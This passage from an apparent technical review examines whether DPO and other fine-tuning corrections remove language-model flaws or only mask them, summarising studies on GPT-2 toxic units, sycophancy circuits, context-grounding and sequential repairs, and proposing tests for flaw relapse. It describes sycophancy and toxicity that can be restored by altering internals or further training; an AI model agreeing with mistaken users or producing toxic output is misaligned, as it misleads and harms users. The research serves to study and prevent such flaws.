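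A KL penalty may help less than expected. Removing it from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, presumably because fresh samples already kept the model close to its original behavior. A developer can still use KL divergence as a warning sign. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model in 48 ways and found that its helpfulness collapsed once it had moved more than about 0.3 nats per token from where it started, or 60 nats over a 200-token answer. The exact limit probably differs between models, but a correction that approaches it is worth checking more closely.

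### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

Even if a correction causes no forgetting, the mechanism behind the flaw may remain in the model. The best-known evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic.

In GPT-2, part of each layer consists of thousands of units that add to the model's internal state $x$:

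$$\text{output} = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Unit $i$ becomes active when the state points in the direction of its key vector $k_i$. It then adds its value vector $v_i$, which makes certain words more likely. The function $g$ is close to zero for inactive units. Lee and colleagues found units whose value vectors promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one such vector from the final state lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

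The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was the chosen answer, and a continuation steered toward toxicity was the rejected one. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Small changes across many layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the directions that activate the toxic units.

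Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten, which made the units easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

This shows that DPO left the toxic units usable, but not that ordinary use would activate them. Lee and colleagues compared the altered model with an unaltered GPT-2, so it is hard to tell how much of the toxicity came from the tenfold boost. In addition, the flaw came from GPT-2's original training on web text. A flaw that DPO introduced may be different, since the model's earlier good behavior probably survives DPO as the toxic units did. The shop assistant could give short answers before DPO taught it to ramble, and a correction may only need to make short answers common again.

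### What sycophancy training leaves in place

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether a model that agrees with a false statement fails to detect the error or detects it and agrees anyway. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the same attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, responded both to false statements and to users with mistaken opinions. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The shared heads therefore help the model resist a mistaken user, but it can judge facts without them.

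Pandey then trained two models with DPO on 1,000 preference pairs about trivia. In some pairs, the preferred answer corrected a mistaken user, and in others it agreed with a user who was right, so the models couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. As a control, Pandey used the same prompts but randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers to remove any consistent preference. In separate tests on new questions, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

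To see what had changed inside the models, Pandey trained a simple classifier to recognize mistaken users from a model's internal activity, then tested it on plain true and false statements. The table shows its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false statement as more suspect than a random true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with shuffled labels |
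|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. In the control, DPO on meaningless labels didn't disturb the signal either, but this adds little information because the real training hardly disturbed it.

Pandey correctly concludes that this kind of training masks the circuit without removing it. The remaining circuit lets the model detect errors, which it needs to do to correct a mistaken user, so removing it would make the model worse. The experiment doesn't show that a separate tendency to agree also remains and could return.

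Pandey's comparison of Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.1-70B comes closer to answering that question. The two models have the same base weights, but Llama-3.3 has newer training, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1. Removing one direction associated with sycophancy from the models' internal activity raised the rate by 27 points in the newer model and by only 10.5 points in the older one. The newer model can still be highly sycophantic, though only after somebody alters its internal activity.

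### An audit of three training methods

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied models that ignore evidence in a prompt when it conflicts with memorized information. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways: five versions of GRPO, three of supervised fine-tuning and one of DPO.

DPO worked best. It raised the share of decisive answers that followed the prompt from 58.6% to 96.4% on the type of question its 4,500 preference pairs covered, but only from 55.8% to 64.6% on a different set of questions. On that second set, supervised training on conflicting evidence reached 62.0%, and none of the GRPO versions exceeded 59.5%. The methods used different data and amounts of training, so the ranking is weak evidence about which loss is better.

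Gupta and Gupta then examined the models in two ways:

1. They disabled one attention head at a time to find the eight that mattered most for following the prompt. Seven of the starting model's top eight were also in the DPO model's top eight. As a check, none of the eight mattered most for recalling memorized facts.
2. They found the direction in the starting model's internal activity that separated cases where it followed the prompt from cases where it relied on memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO model cut the share of answers that followed the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Adding it to the untrained model achieved 35% of DPO's gain without any training.

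DPO seems to have amplified a mechanism the model already had. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that DPO mostly strengthens existing behavior, and it may explain why a few hundred pairs can sometimes be enough. It also means the model can probably still ignore the prompt. Gupta and Gupta caution that finding one stable direction and one stable set of heads doesn't rule out changes elsewhere. Subtracting the direction also made the model give more answers that fit neither source, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

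Forgetting in the same runs varied by model. After DPO, the score on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, stayed at about 44 for the smallest Qwen model. It fell from 56.6 to 53.6 for the 3-billion-parameter version, and by 9.5 points for a Llama model of similar size. The smallest Qwen made about nine tenths of its improvement in following the prompt in the first fifth of training. A developer who tests for the flaw at regular intervals could stop training once most of the improvement has been made, and perhaps avoid some of the forgetting.

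### Whether later corrections undo earlier ones

Developers discover flaws one at a time, so a model may go through many corrections. *Thomson*, for example, used two DPO stages in a row, one for general preferences and one for research tasks. If each later correction undoes 3 nats of an earlier 10-nat improvement, three later corrections undo 9 nats, though no single round looks harmful.

*RESCUE* tested five repairs in sequence, each changing only a small part of the model. Liu and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong and had another model correct each answer with as few changes as possible. They then searched for a small set of units they could switch off to fix the errors without affecting problems the model already solved. They refined the set by sampling new answers, switched unnecessary units back on, and trained only the weights of the units that remained. A set for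 one type of error covered less than 1% of the eligible units.

Each of the five repairs dealt with a different type of error in school mathematics. The table shows percent accuracy on each type right after its repair and after all five repairs.

| Repair | Qwen3-8B, right after | Qwen3-8B, after all five | Llama-3.1-8B, right after | Llama-3.1-8B, after all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 99 | 95 | 91 |
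| Second | 100 | 99 | 87 | 79 |
| Third | 97 | 89 | 100 | 94 |
| Fourth | 94 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| Fifth | 76 | 76 | 100 | 100 |

No repair lost more than 8 points. However, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on full sets of similar problems, including the ones they had used to find the units. In a separate test with reworded problems, switching off the original units raised Qwen's accuracy by only 15 points on average, compared with about 87 points on the original wording. The repairs may therefore be narrow, which would also make them less likely to interfere with each other.

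The five types of error also don't conflict, since a model can learn to calculate change and convert units at the same time. Other corrections can conflict. For example, training a model to resist pressure can make it ignore good evidence. The experiment shows that repairs can accumulate, but Liu and colleagues didn't run the same sequence with DPO or LoRA, so we can't predict from it how well DPO corrections would survive.

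One way to avoid the problem is to retrain the model from before the first correction on all the pairs collected so far, as Muldrew and colleagues did in every round of their active selection. The model then learns all the corrections together, and with only a few thousand pairs, the extra training takes little compute. The method doesn't suit rounds that depend on fresh samples, because the answers from later models may be a poor match for the original one.

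How a developer trains the first correction could matter too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes FRPO, which aims to make good behavior survive later fine-tuning. FRPO models did better than GRPO models on safety and helpfulness across a wide range of later training settings. A similar approach might help iterative DPO, but it would need testing.

### How to tell whether a correction will last

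The studies of model internals can't settle whether DPO corrections last, because a mechanism can remain without affecting any answer. A better experiment would compare a corrected model with one that never had the flaw. Researchers would use DPO to train two models from the same checkpoint, with labels that teach only one of them a flaw, such as ignoring allergies. They would then correct the flawed model in separate runs with offline DPO on written pairs, iterative DPO on its own samples, and supervised fine-tuning. Every run should stop once the flaw has fallen to 1% of answers to new prompts, since a weaker correction would cause less forgetting.

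To measure forgetting, the researchers would run the same unrelated benchmarks on every model. They would also repeat each correction at several learning rates, because a difference between offline and iterative DPO could otherwise be due to a poorly chosen rate for one of them.

They would then try to bring the flaw back:

- **Ordinary training.** Fine-tune every model on the same harmless data and check whether the flaw returns. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 answers from each model.
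- **Relearning.** Train every model on 10, 30 and 100 flawed answers. If the corrected models pick up the flaw faster than the model that never had it, some of it was still there.
- **Flawed openings.** Make each model continue an answer that already shows the flaw. Gemma did badly on this kind of test after its 280-pair correction.
- **Further corrections.** Correct three other flaws in turn, with and without replay, and retest the first one each time.

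If a corrected model resists all of these attempts as well as the model that never had the flaw, the correction has worked for practical purposes, even if some of the flaw remains in the weights. If it fails only when its answer is started for it with a flawed opening, the developer could add pairs that begin partway through a bad answer, with a continuation that recovers as the preferred response. A flaw that returns after ordinary fine-tuning is more serious, because the developer would have to test for it again after every later change to the model.
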